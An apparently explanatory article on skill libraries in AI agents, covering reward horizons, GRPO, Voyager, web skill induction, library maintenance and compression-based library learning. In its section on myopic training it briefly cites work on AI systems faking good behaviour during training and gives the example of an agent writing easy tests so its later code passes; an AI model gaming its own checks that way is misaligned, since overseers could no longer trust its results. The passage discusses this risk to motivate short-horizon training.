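# Tool making and skill libraries in AI agents when the payoff comes after the current task

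## What is a reusable skill, and why can its payoff fall outside the current task?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps. It writes a command or some code, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next action. Many agents can also save what they write, such as a function that worked in one task, and reuse it in a later task instead of solving the problem again. Researchers call these stored procedures skills and the collection a skill library. Interest in them is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, covers 124 papers, 2 of them from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

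Reusable code usually takes more work to write than code that only has to run once. The agent does this extra work during the current task, but most of the savings come in later tasks. An agent rewarded during training only for its current task may therefore have no reason to do the extra work, even when it would save many times as much work later.

### A login function in AppWorld

AppWorld, a test environment for agents, simulates nine everyday apps, including Spotify and the payment app Venmo. The agent operates them by writing Python code that calls their APIs, the commands each app offers to other programs. Suppose a user asks how many songs are in their Spotify library. The agent must first log in. According to the agent instructions in *DAEDALUS* (2026), it has to fetch the list of the user's passwords, pick the entry for Spotify, log in with the user's email address, and pass the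 returned access token to every later call. The songs then arrive in pages, so the agent must request one page after another until it gets an empty one. The agent's starting notes in *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) include this paging loop as a single line of code.

An agent can log in to a service and collect a list with a throwaway script that has the user's email address typed into it, or it can write a function that logs any user in and collects every page of any list. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows both approaches for the login step. The ordinary agent writes a few lines that work for one address, while the skill-writing agent defines a function, `spotify_login`, that takes any email address, looks up the password, logs in and returns the result. It then calls the function once. Both approaches work for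 the current task, but the function is longer, and the prompt also specifies declared data types, a description with a usage example, parameters in place of fixed values, and a generic name (`spotify_get_songs_by_genre` rather than `get_pop_songs`, for example). Hardly any of this extra work helps complete the current task.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the benefit comes on a later task. In the first task, a user wants to message any parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account. In the next, another user wants to do the same for siblings and roommates. The trained agent took about fourteen steps on the first task, which included reading documentation and writing five functions. On the second, it called those five functions in sequence without looking anything up. This is a favourable pair, because AppWorld groups its tasks in threes with nearly the same instructions,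 and the functions would save less work on less similar tasks. If the second request had never come, making the functions general would have had very little benefit.

### Tools, skills and libraries

A tool is a callable piece of code, with a name and a description, that an agent can run. A skill is a stored procedure, in code or prose, that an agent can reuse. Once the agent has saved `spotify_login`, it is both a tool and a skill. Usage varies between papers. Li uses "tool" for code that someone outside supplies and "skill" for what the agent proposes, revises and maintains, so the same Python function can be a tool in one system and a skill in another.

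A library also needs a way to retrieve the skills relevant to the current task, because even a well-written skill can't help if it is never found. In *SkillWeaver* (2025), whose agents work on websites, a language model reads the list of stored functions, breaks the task into steps and names the functions that might help. The system then adds the call format and description of each of these functions to the agent's prompt.

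Skills come in three main forms. The simplest is the executable function. Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, stored its skills as functions. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. The function takes a list of places and a target object, goes to each place, opens it if it is closed, and stops as soon as it sees the object. The agent can test such a function directly, and each later use takes little more than a single call.

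Some skills are written instructions that the agent carries out itself. One in *MIND-Skill* (2026) describes much the same process as the login-and-paging function: get a token, loop through the pages until one is empty, find the right item, change it, and fetch it again to check. It also lists common mistakes, such as missing items on later pages. A skill like this is easy to adapt to an app that works slightly differently, but the agent has to read it and carry out every step each time. It is also harder to check because, as Li points out, a written lesson can only be tested indirectly, by whether later tasks go better.

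Many written skills now use the SKILL.md format, which Anthropic published as an open standard in December 2025 and explains in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which has a short name, a description of up to 1,024 characters, and instructions in any format. The folder may also hold scripts. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, so an unused skill takes up only about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The agent reads the full instructions when they seem relevant to a task, and opens the other files only if it needs them.

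Finally, a workflow fixes the order of steps for a recurring job. For example, one workflow in *SKILL-DISCO* posts to a copy of the Reddit website by opening the form, filling in the address, title and text, choosing a forum, and submitting. *SKILL-DISCO* writes this workflow as code, but it could also be written as a checklist or a graph of steps, so the forms overlap in practice.

### Episodes, returns and GRPO

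Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, scoring what happened, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. These scores are called rewards, and agents often train on an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result. In AppWorld, for example, a hand-written program inspects the state of the apps after the agent has finished and returns a completion rate between 0 and 1.

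An episode is the stretch of activity whose rewards training adds together. *TAPO* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language-model agents, with one task description, a series of actions and observations, and a signal of success or failure at the end. One task is one episode, an arrangement that amounts to per-task scoring. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the episode. A discount factor $\gamma$, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) allows to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, sets how much the later ones count:

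$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. With $\gamma$ close to 0, almost nothing counts except the next reward, and the agent learns behaviour that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as short-sighted. *EPO* (2025) trains agents at the other extreme, with $\gamma = 1$ and a reward only on the last turn, so every action has a return of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

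A discount factor of $\gamma = 1$ makes an agent as far-sighted as possible only up to the end of the episode. The sum of rewards stops there, so a reward in the next episode counts for zero whatever the value of $\gamma$.

Many of the training methods for such agents build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If there are $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

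$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage means that the attempt beat the group average, and training makes its actions more likely. A negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the agent tries the Spotify task four times and succeeds three times. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. The standard deviation is about 0.433 when calculated by dividing by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Each success gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about 0.58, and the failure gets about −1.73. Some versions, including that of Wang and colleagues, don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

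When the reward depends only on the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* assigns an attempt's advantage to every token in it. Suppose that one of the three successful attempts contained a reusable login function, while the other two hard-coded the user's address. All three get the same advantage, 0.58, even though only one produced a reusable function. If all four attempts had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group. (The version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to prevent division by zero in such cases.)

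### Where the payoff can fall

Sometimes a tool helps later in the same task. An agent that has to go through a user's playlists, albums and liked songs can write the paging function once and call it three times. Ordinary training can credit this because the benefit arrives before the final score. Under a pure outcome reward, however, the benefit counts only if it makes success more likely. Saving steps can do that when turns are limited. Wang and colleagues' baseline training, for example, allowed at most 40 turns per attempt, so an agent that wasted turns could run out.

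The payoff may also come in a later task of the same episode, if training episodes contain more than one task. Wang and colleagues observe that traditional methods typically consider rewards only for individual examples. They trained on pairs of similar AppWorld tasks. Functions from the first task stay available in the second, and the first task receives a bonus if the second uses one of them and both tasks succeed. This bonus is cross-task credit, which means crediting an action for rewards in later tasks.

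The payoff can also come after the episode has ended. An agent may call a function months later for a different user, or a different agent may call it. For a library that people rely on, most of the value probably comes from this later use, but it adds nothing to the agent's reward for writing the function. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, defines the episode roughly as the span of time beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without training actively penalising it. Training therefore treats an agent that leaves behind excellent tools the same as one that leaves none, as long as they score the same on the episode.

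Reusing the saved `spotify_login` skill on the next task counts only if the two tasks share an episode, which does not depend on the skill itself.

Agents do write reusable functions without such credit, often because people ask them to. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) uses a prompt requesting functions general enough to apply to similar tasks, and Anthropic advises users to have its model Claude record successful approaches as skills. In these cases, the foresight comes from whoever wrote the prompt. Anthropic hopes agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. It would then matter more whether training gives them a reason to.

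### Myopic training, by the step and by the task

Myopic training gives an action no credit for rewards beyond a fixed short horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with a horizon of a single step, so each action earns only the reward for that step, which is the same as setting $\gamma$ to 0. So that the agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, the reward can include an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer must base this judgement on their own expectations, not on observed outcomes. A paging function that proves useful two steps later therefore gets credit only if the overseer thought it a good idea when the agent wrote it.

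With a horizon of one task, training counts rewards that come later in the same task but none that come after it ends. Ordinary training with one task per episode is myopic in this sense, even if no one chose it for that reason. From here on, "myopic training" means this one-task kind unless stated otherwise. It removes the incentive to work toward payoffs after the task, but it doesn't prevent behavior that leads to them. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents with short-sighted training can still behave in ways that work over longer spans, much as language models that learn only to predict the next token can produce coherent paragraphs.

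Some safety researchers favor short horizons because training that rewards long sequences of actions can teach an agent plans that score well but that people would reject if they understood them. For example, an agent might write easy tests so that its own later code will pass. A one-step horizon removes the incentive to set up such plans, but the agent also loses some good plans that no overseer could have foreseen.

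Like those plans, writing a reusable tool earns the agent nothing now, and the agent does it because it will help later. A cut-off on later rewards removes the incentive for both. How, then, can making tools earn a reward when the benefit arrives in another task or after training ends? And what do agents and their users lose when it earns none?

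## How do agents write skills and use them again?

Many skill libraries follow the cycle that Voyager, a Minecraft agent, used in 2023. The agent attempts a task, something checks the result, the system saves the code if it worked, and the agent looks it up when it gets a similar task. Later systems differ mainly in when they write the skill, what form it takes and how strictly they test it.

### Voyager, step by step

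Minecraft has no fixed goal, and its items build on one another, from wooden tools through stone and iron to diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent that uses GPT-4 only through prompts. They never updated the model's weights, so the agent could store what it learned only in its skill library and its record of past tasks.

The cycle starts with the automatic curriculum, which chooses a task. A prompt gives GPT-4 the agent's inventory, surroundings and health, along with the tasks it has completed and failed, and GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as crafting a certain item. Under the prompt's rules, the task must be new but not too hard. The rules also exclude building and planting, because the agent has no vision and can't easily confirm that it has placed a block correctly.

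A second prompt asks GPT-4 for a JavaScript function that carries out the task. The prompt also includes ready-made commands such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, plus the stored skills that look most relevant. The function runs in the game, and the results go into the next prompt. Sometimes the results show that an ingredient is missing, for example that an iron chestplate needs seven more iron ingots, or that the code crashed. In one example, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and changed it to a wooden axe after seeing the error.

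The next step is self-verification. A separate GPT-4 prompt compares the agent's state with the task to check whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests a fix if it hasn't. If the agent still hasn't succeeded after four rounds of writing and checking, it drops the task and gets another from the curriculum. The check sometimes makes mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

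If the check passes, the function goes into the library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the code under that vector. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for solving it. The system combines this suggestion with feedback from the game, turns the result into a vector, and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match best. A suggestion for making a stone shovel will probably mention sticks and planks, so the search can find skills that the word "shovel" alone would miss.

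Stored skills can also call one another. `craftWoodenPlanks` checks the inventory for logs and calls `mineWoodLog` if there are none. A longer function can then call `craftWoodenPlanks` without dealing with logs.

### What the library added to Voyager

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. That was 3.3 times as many as earlier agents found, according to the 2023 preprint, or 3.1 times, according to the journal version of *Voyager* (Wang et al., 2024). Those agents lacked several of Voyager's parts, however, so comparing Voyager with and without its library is a better test of the library. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran each version three times. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds to reach each goal.

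| Goal | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 7 | 6 |
| Stone tool | 9 | 11 |
| Iron tool | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond tool | no run succeeded | 102 (one run of three) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 36 (two runs of three) | 19 |
| New world: golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| New world: lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| New world: compass | 26 | 18 |

The first four rows come from ordinary exploration, where the library starts empty. The library made almost no difference for the early tools, when there was little to reuse. For the last four rows, the agent kept its library but started in a new world with an empty inventory and tasks it had not seen. Having the library saved between 6 and 17 rounds per task. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, failed all twelve attempts at these tasks without Voyager's library and succeeded in four of twelve with it.

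Three runs per condition is very few, and the diamond tool result comes from a single run. The round counts also leave out the prompting that built the library. The library helped the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with longer tasks, but a current model might need it less or make better use of it.

The library was also not the most important part of the agent. When Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced the curriculum with random tasks, the agent found 93% fewer items, and when they removed self-verification, it found 73% fewer. For the version without a library, they report only that progress levelled off in the later stages.

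### Turning a finished web task into a skill

In Voyager, the code that completes the task becomes the skill. Web agents often act one click at a time, so they finish a task with a list of clicks and no function to save. Agent Workflow Memory, a 2024 system, saves written steps instead. If a model judges that an attempt succeeded, a language model turns the list of clicks into steps, and the system adds them to the agent's prompt for later tasks.

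Agent Skill Induction, the method in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, writes Python functions instead. Suppose a user of a shop's admin site asks how many reviews contain the word "satisfied". The agent clicks "Marketing", clicks "All Reviews", types the word, presses search, and answers 2. If a language model judges that the attempt succeeded, the system removes any steps that caused errors, and the model writes two functions, `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews`. The first is specific to this site, while the second takes any search term.

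The system then tests the functions by replaying the task with them in place of the clicks. It cuts every ordinary action after the last call to a new function, so the agent has to finish the task again from there. Otherwise the replay would include the original attempt's last step, sending the user "2", and would give the right answer even if the new functions did nothing. The system adds the functions to the library only if the model judges the replay correct, the replay uses at least one new function, and every such call changes something on the page. Functions passed on only 15.6% of occasions, while Agent Workflow Memory, which has no such test, added new skills on 31.4%.

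WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, the agent completed 32.7% of them without skills, 36.3% with written workflows and 40.4% with tested functions. The 23.5% improvement in the abstract is relative; the absolute gain is 7.7 points. The functions also reduced the average number of steps from 5.6 to 5.0, whereas the workflows raised it to 5.9.

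Most of this gain seems to come from testing the skills rather than making them callable. On the shopping site, the agent reached 40.1% when it could call the tested functions and 39.0% when it could only read text versions of them. With untested text workflows, it reached 32.6% in this comparison and 34.8% in the main results. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of testing, because the tested text began as code and the functions had clearer boundaries than the workflows. One workflow, for example, mixed searching for a product with adding it to a wish list.

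Callable functions have a larger advantage on long tasks that repeat the same procedures. When asked to change both a billing and a shipping address, the agent without skills ran out of its 50 steps. The agent with written workflows took 27, and the one with functions took 4. The researchers designed these longer tasks to show what reusable functions can do, so the results probably favour functions more than most tasks would.

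In *SkillWeaver*, an agent explores a website without waiting for users' tasks. It proposes short practice tasks, attempts them, and turns the successful attempts into functions. On Drugs.com, for example, it wrote a function that identifies a pill from its imprint, colour and shape. A language model judges each attempt, then makes up inputs to test the function, and the system debugs whatever fails. The function's description includes a log of earlier uses. The pill function's log records that the selector for the search button had matched several elements on the page, and that a more specific selector fixed the problem.

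After 160 rounds of this on each site, a GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena rose by a relative 31.8% according to the abstract, or 39.8% according to the results section. On 57 tasks on four live websites, the relative gain was 39.8%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained 54.3% on WebArena from functions that GPT-4o had written, so a capable model can prepare a library for a cheaper one.

An agent that practices first has a library ready before the first user arrives, but it has to guess what users will want. Agent Skill Induction learns from real requests, so it writes skills for things at least one person has asked for. Testing matters even more when the tasks are guesses. According to Li's survey, SkillWeaver without its practice and verification stages did worse on the hardest web tasks than an agent with no library.

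All these methods also need successful attempts to learn from, which are still scarce in robotics. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in which a general model plans and calls on other components, including trained movement policies. Without any training for the purpose, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 22.48% success rate across 42 simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best specially trained policy tested. Even at the higher rate, a robot that saves only successful attempts would discard more than three out of four.

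### Writing during the task, and skill folders

An agent can also write a function partway through a task and call it immediately. DynaSaur, a 2024 agent by Nguyen and colleagues, acts by writing Python code, so when no existing function suits the next step, it can define a new one, run it, and keep it for later tasks. The AppWorld agent that wrote `spotify_login` works in much the same way. The function can start to make up for the effort of writing it before the task ends. But the agent writes it before anyone knows whether the task will succeed, so there is less evidence that it is worth keeping.

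A SKILL.md folder can combine instructions that call for judgement with exact code. For example, it might explain in prose how to decide which records to correct, and include a script that corrects them. Li notes that the format is easy to move between models, provided the new model follows instructions well enough.

Agents can also write and revise these folders. In SkillFlow-Bench, which Li reviews, an agent works through 166 tasks in 20 families. It starts each family with an empty library and updates its skill files based on what happened in earlier tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62.65% to 71.08% with its own skills. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.60 points, although its skill-use rate was 66.87%, and GPT 5.3 Codex lost 6.02 points. The weaker results often came with a growing number of narrow files or a mistaken skill that the agent carried forward.

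*Skill-Pro* has a more systematic way to revise written skills. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, give each skill three parts: when to start using it, what to do, and when to stop. After a batch of attempts, a language model suggests changes to each part, merges the suggestions that recur, and drafts a new version. The system then estimates whether the new version would be better from the attempts it already has. For each past action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, it calculates

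$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega')}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the action, $\omega$ is the old skill and $\omega'$ is the new one. A ratio of 2 means that the new wording would make the action twice as likely. The system also estimates how much better or worse than average things went after each action. A good revision should raise the probability of actions that preceded good results and lower that of actions that preceded bad ones. This is cheaper than replaying every task. It can only reweigh actions the agent has already taken, though, so it may miss problems that arise when the new skill leads somewhere unfamiliar.

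### Who decides to save a skill?

Voyager's published pseudocode adds a function to the library whenever the check passes, so the model doesn't decide whether to save it. The request for general code comes from the prompt, which contains the line "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." Wang, Xie and colleagues report that Voyager uses no rewards or weight updates, so GPT-4 could not have learned from their method that saving skills helps with later tasks.

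In the later systems too, people decided in advance that skills were worth saving and built that decision into the software. Agent Skill Induction runs its skill-writing step after every attempt that the judge accepts. SkillWeaver's developers call one component a reward model, but it only sorts practice attempts into successes and failures, and they don't train the agent on the results. Skill-Pro does use task rewards, but it uses them to choose between versions of a text while the model's weights stay fixed. Li covers some systems that do train the model itself with rewards linked to skills, including SAGE, the AppWorld method of Wang, Yan and colleagues.

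Prompting an agent to write skills a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will. Two of the five example skills in Voyager's appendix, `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`, have fixed quantities written into their code. The second also equips an iron pickaxe without first checking that the agent has one, even though the prompt includes an instruction to make this kind of check. Five examples can't show how common this was, but GPT-4 received the same instruction every time, and following it brought no benefit.

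A fixed rule also can't predict which skills will be useful. A system that tries to write a skill after every success will do so whether the request comes once or every day.

### What goes wrong as a library grows

The more skills a library holds, the harder it is to find the right one. In Single-Agent-Skills, the clearest controlled test that Li found, the agent picked the right skill 96–98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills. Accuracy fell to 92% with 64 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. A likely reason is that larger libraries contain more skills with similar descriptions, and only a few fit in the prompt. Sorting skills into a hierarchy delayed the drop. The numbers will depend on the model and the quality of the descriptions, but other studies in the survey had similar results.

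The SKILL.md approach at first shows the agent only names and descriptions, which can leave out what distinguishes two skills. SkillRouter, a system for searching about 80,000 skills, got better results by searching their full text and then reranking the candidates. But better search doesn't solve the problem of deciding when to load a skill. In a test with 26,262 skills, agents loaded skills about as often when the right one was missing or unnecessary as when it was available and needed.

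Skills can also stop working when the environment changes. Agent Skill Induction learned a function called `sort_by_listings` on a simulated shop, where sorting uses a drop-down menu. On Target's real website, sorting opens a sidebar, so the function fails. The agent usually noticed this and avoided the function. An outdated skill that still runs but does the wrong thing is harder to catch because it raises no error.

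Some systems therefore keep testing skills after adding them to the library. PSN, another system in Li's survey, undoes a change to its library if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With only three tasks, a single failure can trigger this, so the rule will sometimes discard a good change. EmbodiSkill, which Li cites, points out that a system also has to distinguish a faulty skill from a sound one that the agent carried out badly. Otherwise it may rewrite correct instructions.

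Near-duplicates build up when a system adds skills but never removes or combines them. For example, one function might search for a product by name and another by name and price. Each may pass its own test, but keeping both takes up space and forces the agent to choose between them. AutoRefine, which maintains skill documents, periodically merges and deletes entries. In a travel-planning test, turning this maintenance off made the library about 4.5 times as large as with maintenance on, reduced the share of it in use from 0.71 to 0.08, and lowered the success rate from 35.6% to 31.1%.

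SkillOps, a 2026 library of executable skills, tries to find such problems early by recording what conditions each skill needs, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it can fail. It also keeps a graph of which skills depend on one another, which are redundant and which could serve as substitutes. The system uses this information to merge, repair and retire skills. Li reports that it succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, compared with 71.9% without this maintenance.

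Merging skills takes more care than deleting an unused one. If several skills call `search_product`, replacing it with a version that takes its inputs in a different order will break all of them, even if the new version is better on its own. The system has to update and retest every caller, or keep the old version as well.

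## How can solved tasks be turned into shared code afterwards?

Voyager and the web agents write each skill from a single task, so near-duplicates pile up and the system has to merge them later. In another approach, the agent first solves each task however it can. A separate process then finds code that recurs across the finished solutions, moves it into a library and rewrites the solutions to call it. Programmers call this refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

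Suppose an agent has written ten AppWorld scripts, each with its own lines for logging in and its own loop for collecting pages. A reader couldn't tell from one script whether a general login function would be useful, but the repetition is obvious across all ten. Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal point out in *ReGAL* (2024) that a single one-off task gives no reason to write anything but a one-off script.

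### Counting the size of the whole collection

The process needs a rule for choosing what to move, because a library could hold any fragment of any program. The usual rule is minimum description length, which picks the library that makes the library and all the programs written with it as short as possible in total. In the notation of *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

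$$\text{total} = \text{length}(L) + \sum_i \text{length}(p_i \mid L)$$

where $L$ is the library and $p_i$ is the $i$-th program, rewritten to use it. Both terms are necessary. If the library cost nothing, the shortest arrangement would be to store every program whole and call it by name. If only the library counted, the best one would be empty.

Take a 12-token pattern that recurs in the solved programs. Storing it as a function costs 14 tokens, because a function needs a name as well as a body, and each call costs 3. Replacing $n$ copies of the pattern changes the total by

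$$14 + 3n - 12n = 14 - 9n$$

Moving the pattern into the library adds 5 tokens to the total code length if the pattern is used once, but saves 4 if it is used twice and 31 if it is used five times. The process therefore moves the pattern only if it occurs at least twice. This calculation covers only the length of the code. Recovering the money and time spent making a tool can take many more uses.

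Length can also be measured by probability instead of by the number of tokens. In information theory, something with probability $P$ has a description length of $-\log P$, so more predictable code counts as shorter. Several of the methods below use this measure.

### DreamCoder's wake and sleep phases

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) starts with a few basic commands and learns from 100 to 200 small programming tasks in one domain, such as editing text or drawing pictures. It searches through possible programs without a language model, using a neural network to guide where it looks first, and alternates between a wake phase and two sleep phases.

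In the wake phase, the library stays fixed while the system tries to solve tasks. A task might be a few lists of numbers along with their sorted versions. The network uses these examples to estimate which library functions the solution is likely to need. The system then runs programs in order of estimated probability and keeps up to five that work for each task.

The first sleep phase, abstraction, keeps the solutions and changes the library. It looks for

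$$L^* = \arg\max_L \; P(L) \prod_x \max_{\rho} P(x \mid \rho)\, P(\rho \mid L)$$

where $x$ is a task and $\rho$ is any refactored version of the solution found for it. When a task consists of inputs and outputs, $P(x \mid \rho)$ is 1 if the program solves it and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the negative logarithm turns the products into sums, so maximising this expression is the same as minimising the size of the library plus the size of the rewritten programs. The system adds functions until no further addition improves the score.

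Two programs can share an idea without sharing much text, which makes the common part hard to find. In an example from Ellis and colleagues, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. They look different when written with only basic commands. If DreamCoder rewrites both in the right way, they share the standard function `map`, which applies an operation to every element of a list. There are about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings. DreamCoder can store them in a compact structure with about a million nodes, which it builds in minutes, while listing them one by one would take centuries.

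The second sleep phase, dreaming, trains the neural network. Half of the training examples are tasks the system solved while awake, and the other half come from random programs built from library functions. Each random program defines a new practice task, which the system solves, and the network learns to predict the solution from the task. As the library improves, the practice tasks become more varied and more like the real ones.

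The two sleep phases make up for each other's weaknesses. Search difficulty grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. A larger library shortens programs but adds functions to choose from, much as agents with large skill libraries have trouble picking the right skill. Training the network reduces the number of plausible functions again.

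Shared code can make programs much shorter and faster to find. After six rounds, DreamCoder took under ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list with five function calls, by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original commands, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

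On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. It solved close to 100% of held-out tasks in drawing and in building block towers, while no alternative passed 60%, including DreamCoder without its abstraction phase and DreamCoder without its dreaming phase. Ellis and colleagues also tried versions that saved whole solutions as new functions, as Voyager does. These solved fewer held-out tasks than the version that compressed, so reusing old solutions doesn't account for all of the benefit.

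DreamCoder typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors to learn a domain. In the most extreme test, it started with little more than the basic commands of a 1959 programming language and derived most of the standard list functions, using about a year of processor time.

### Stitch and faster compression

DreamCoder's abstraction phase becomes very slow when programs are long. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly instead of rewriting the programs first. Stitch scores a function by how much it shortens the collection of programs, minus the space needed to store it. The best functions are therefore large and fit in many places, but a more detailed function usually fits in fewer places.

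Stitch starts with a pattern that is just a gap and fills it in piece by piece. In one example, "3 plus something" becomes "3 plus something times something", which occurs once in each of three arithmetic programs. Adding detail to a pattern never makes it fit more places, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save and abandon the pattern if that is less than the best function so far saves. For example, if the best function saves 31 tokens and an unfinished pattern fits only two places of 12 tokens each, completing the pattern could save at most 24 tokens, so Stitch can skip every function built from it.

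On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch found a function in tens of milliseconds, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, and used less than a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's. Bowers and colleagues then tried eight sets of 250 longer programs, which draw objects or build towers. They built each library from 80% of a set and tested it on the rest. For drawings of nuts and bolts, the programs used to build the library became 12.0 times shorter, and the test programs became 11.6 times shorter. The relative gap was largest for bridges, at 4.4 and 3.8 times. The functions weren't specific to the programs they came from, although both groups were random samples of the same kind of program.

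Stitch matches the form of code, not its meaning, so it can't detect that $2 \times 8$ and $7 \times 2$ both double a number. Bowers and colleagues partly addressed this by running a version of Stitch after a single step of DreamCoder's rewriting. This combination found all five of the list functions they were looking for in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder alone needed more than two and a half days.

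### LILO and ReGAL bring in language models

DreamCoder spent much of its time discovering things that any programmer knows. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for that part of the work. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, writes candidate programs from a description of each task, and a slower search also tries to solve tasks. Stitch then compresses the solutions by turning code they share into new functions. Stitch only numbers these functions, so another language model gives each one a name and a description. In a text-editing domain, for example, Stitch found that many solutions contained "a or e or i or o or u" and stored it as `fn_42`. The language model renamed it `vowel_regex`, and later functions used it to define consonants.

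The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The first row shows a later version of DreamCoder that also uses task descriptions.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

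LILO beat DreamCoder in all three domains, but the system in the third row is the better comparison for judging the library because it uses the same language model and kind of search as LILO. LILO scored less than one point higher than that system in two domains and 11 points higher in drawing, where LILO's results had a standard deviation of 22 points.

Without the search, the library could make results worse. On text editing, the language model's score fell from 76.1% to 53.2% when it had to use numbered library functions. Adding names and descriptions raised the score only to 62.9%. In drawing, they made no difference, and some of the descriptions were wrong.

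The library helped a plain search much more than it helped the language model. Grand and colleagues froze each final library and ran a search with no language model and no task descriptions. With the original commands, the search solved 22.0% of the text-editing tasks, 29.1% of the scene questions and 0.9% of the drawings. With LILO's library, it solved 64.3%, 92.6% and 41.1%. The language model probably gained less because it already had concepts such as "vowel".

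DreamCoder, Stitch and LILO work with a compact mathematical notation for functions, which few programmers use. ReGAL works with Python, and a language model does the refactoring. It groups similar tasks, then gives GPT-3.5 a batch of them with their solutions and asks for shared helper functions and rewritten programs. It runs each rewritten program and compares the result with the original's. If the results match, the helpers go into the library; otherwise GPT-3.5 is given the error and tries again. From time to time ReGAL also asks for repairs to functions that fail some of their tests, such as a triangle function with a small size written into it, and deletes those that still fail too often. (TroVE, another 2024 system, also deletes functions but doesn't refactor.) ReGAL relies on the language model's choice of what to share and on running the code, and doesn't calculate a description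 length.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the libraries on five kinds of task, against an agent that had the same number of worked examples but no library. With a library, CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, rose from 45.6% to 57.1% on drawing, from 42.8% to 68.9% on questions about dates, and from 18.8% to 26.9% on a text version of Minecraft crafting. But the 7B version stayed at 34.5% on drawing, and CodeLlama-13B dropped slightly on maths problems about tables, from 29.1% to 27.9%. The agents rarely used the library unless the prompt told them to think first about which functions might help.

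### From short programs to whole repositories

These tests all used short programs. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, applied the same idea to ordinary software. Their method, Librarian, sorts programs into small groups with similar structure. For each group, a language model writes several candidate refactorings, each with new library functions and new versions of the programs. Librarian rejects any candidate in which a program passes fewer tests than before. Among the rest it picks the one with the lowest

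$$-\log p(L) + \sum_n -\log p(\rho'_n \mid L)$$

where $\rho'_n$ is the new version of program $n$, and a language model supplies the probabilities. If every candidate fails, the original code stays.

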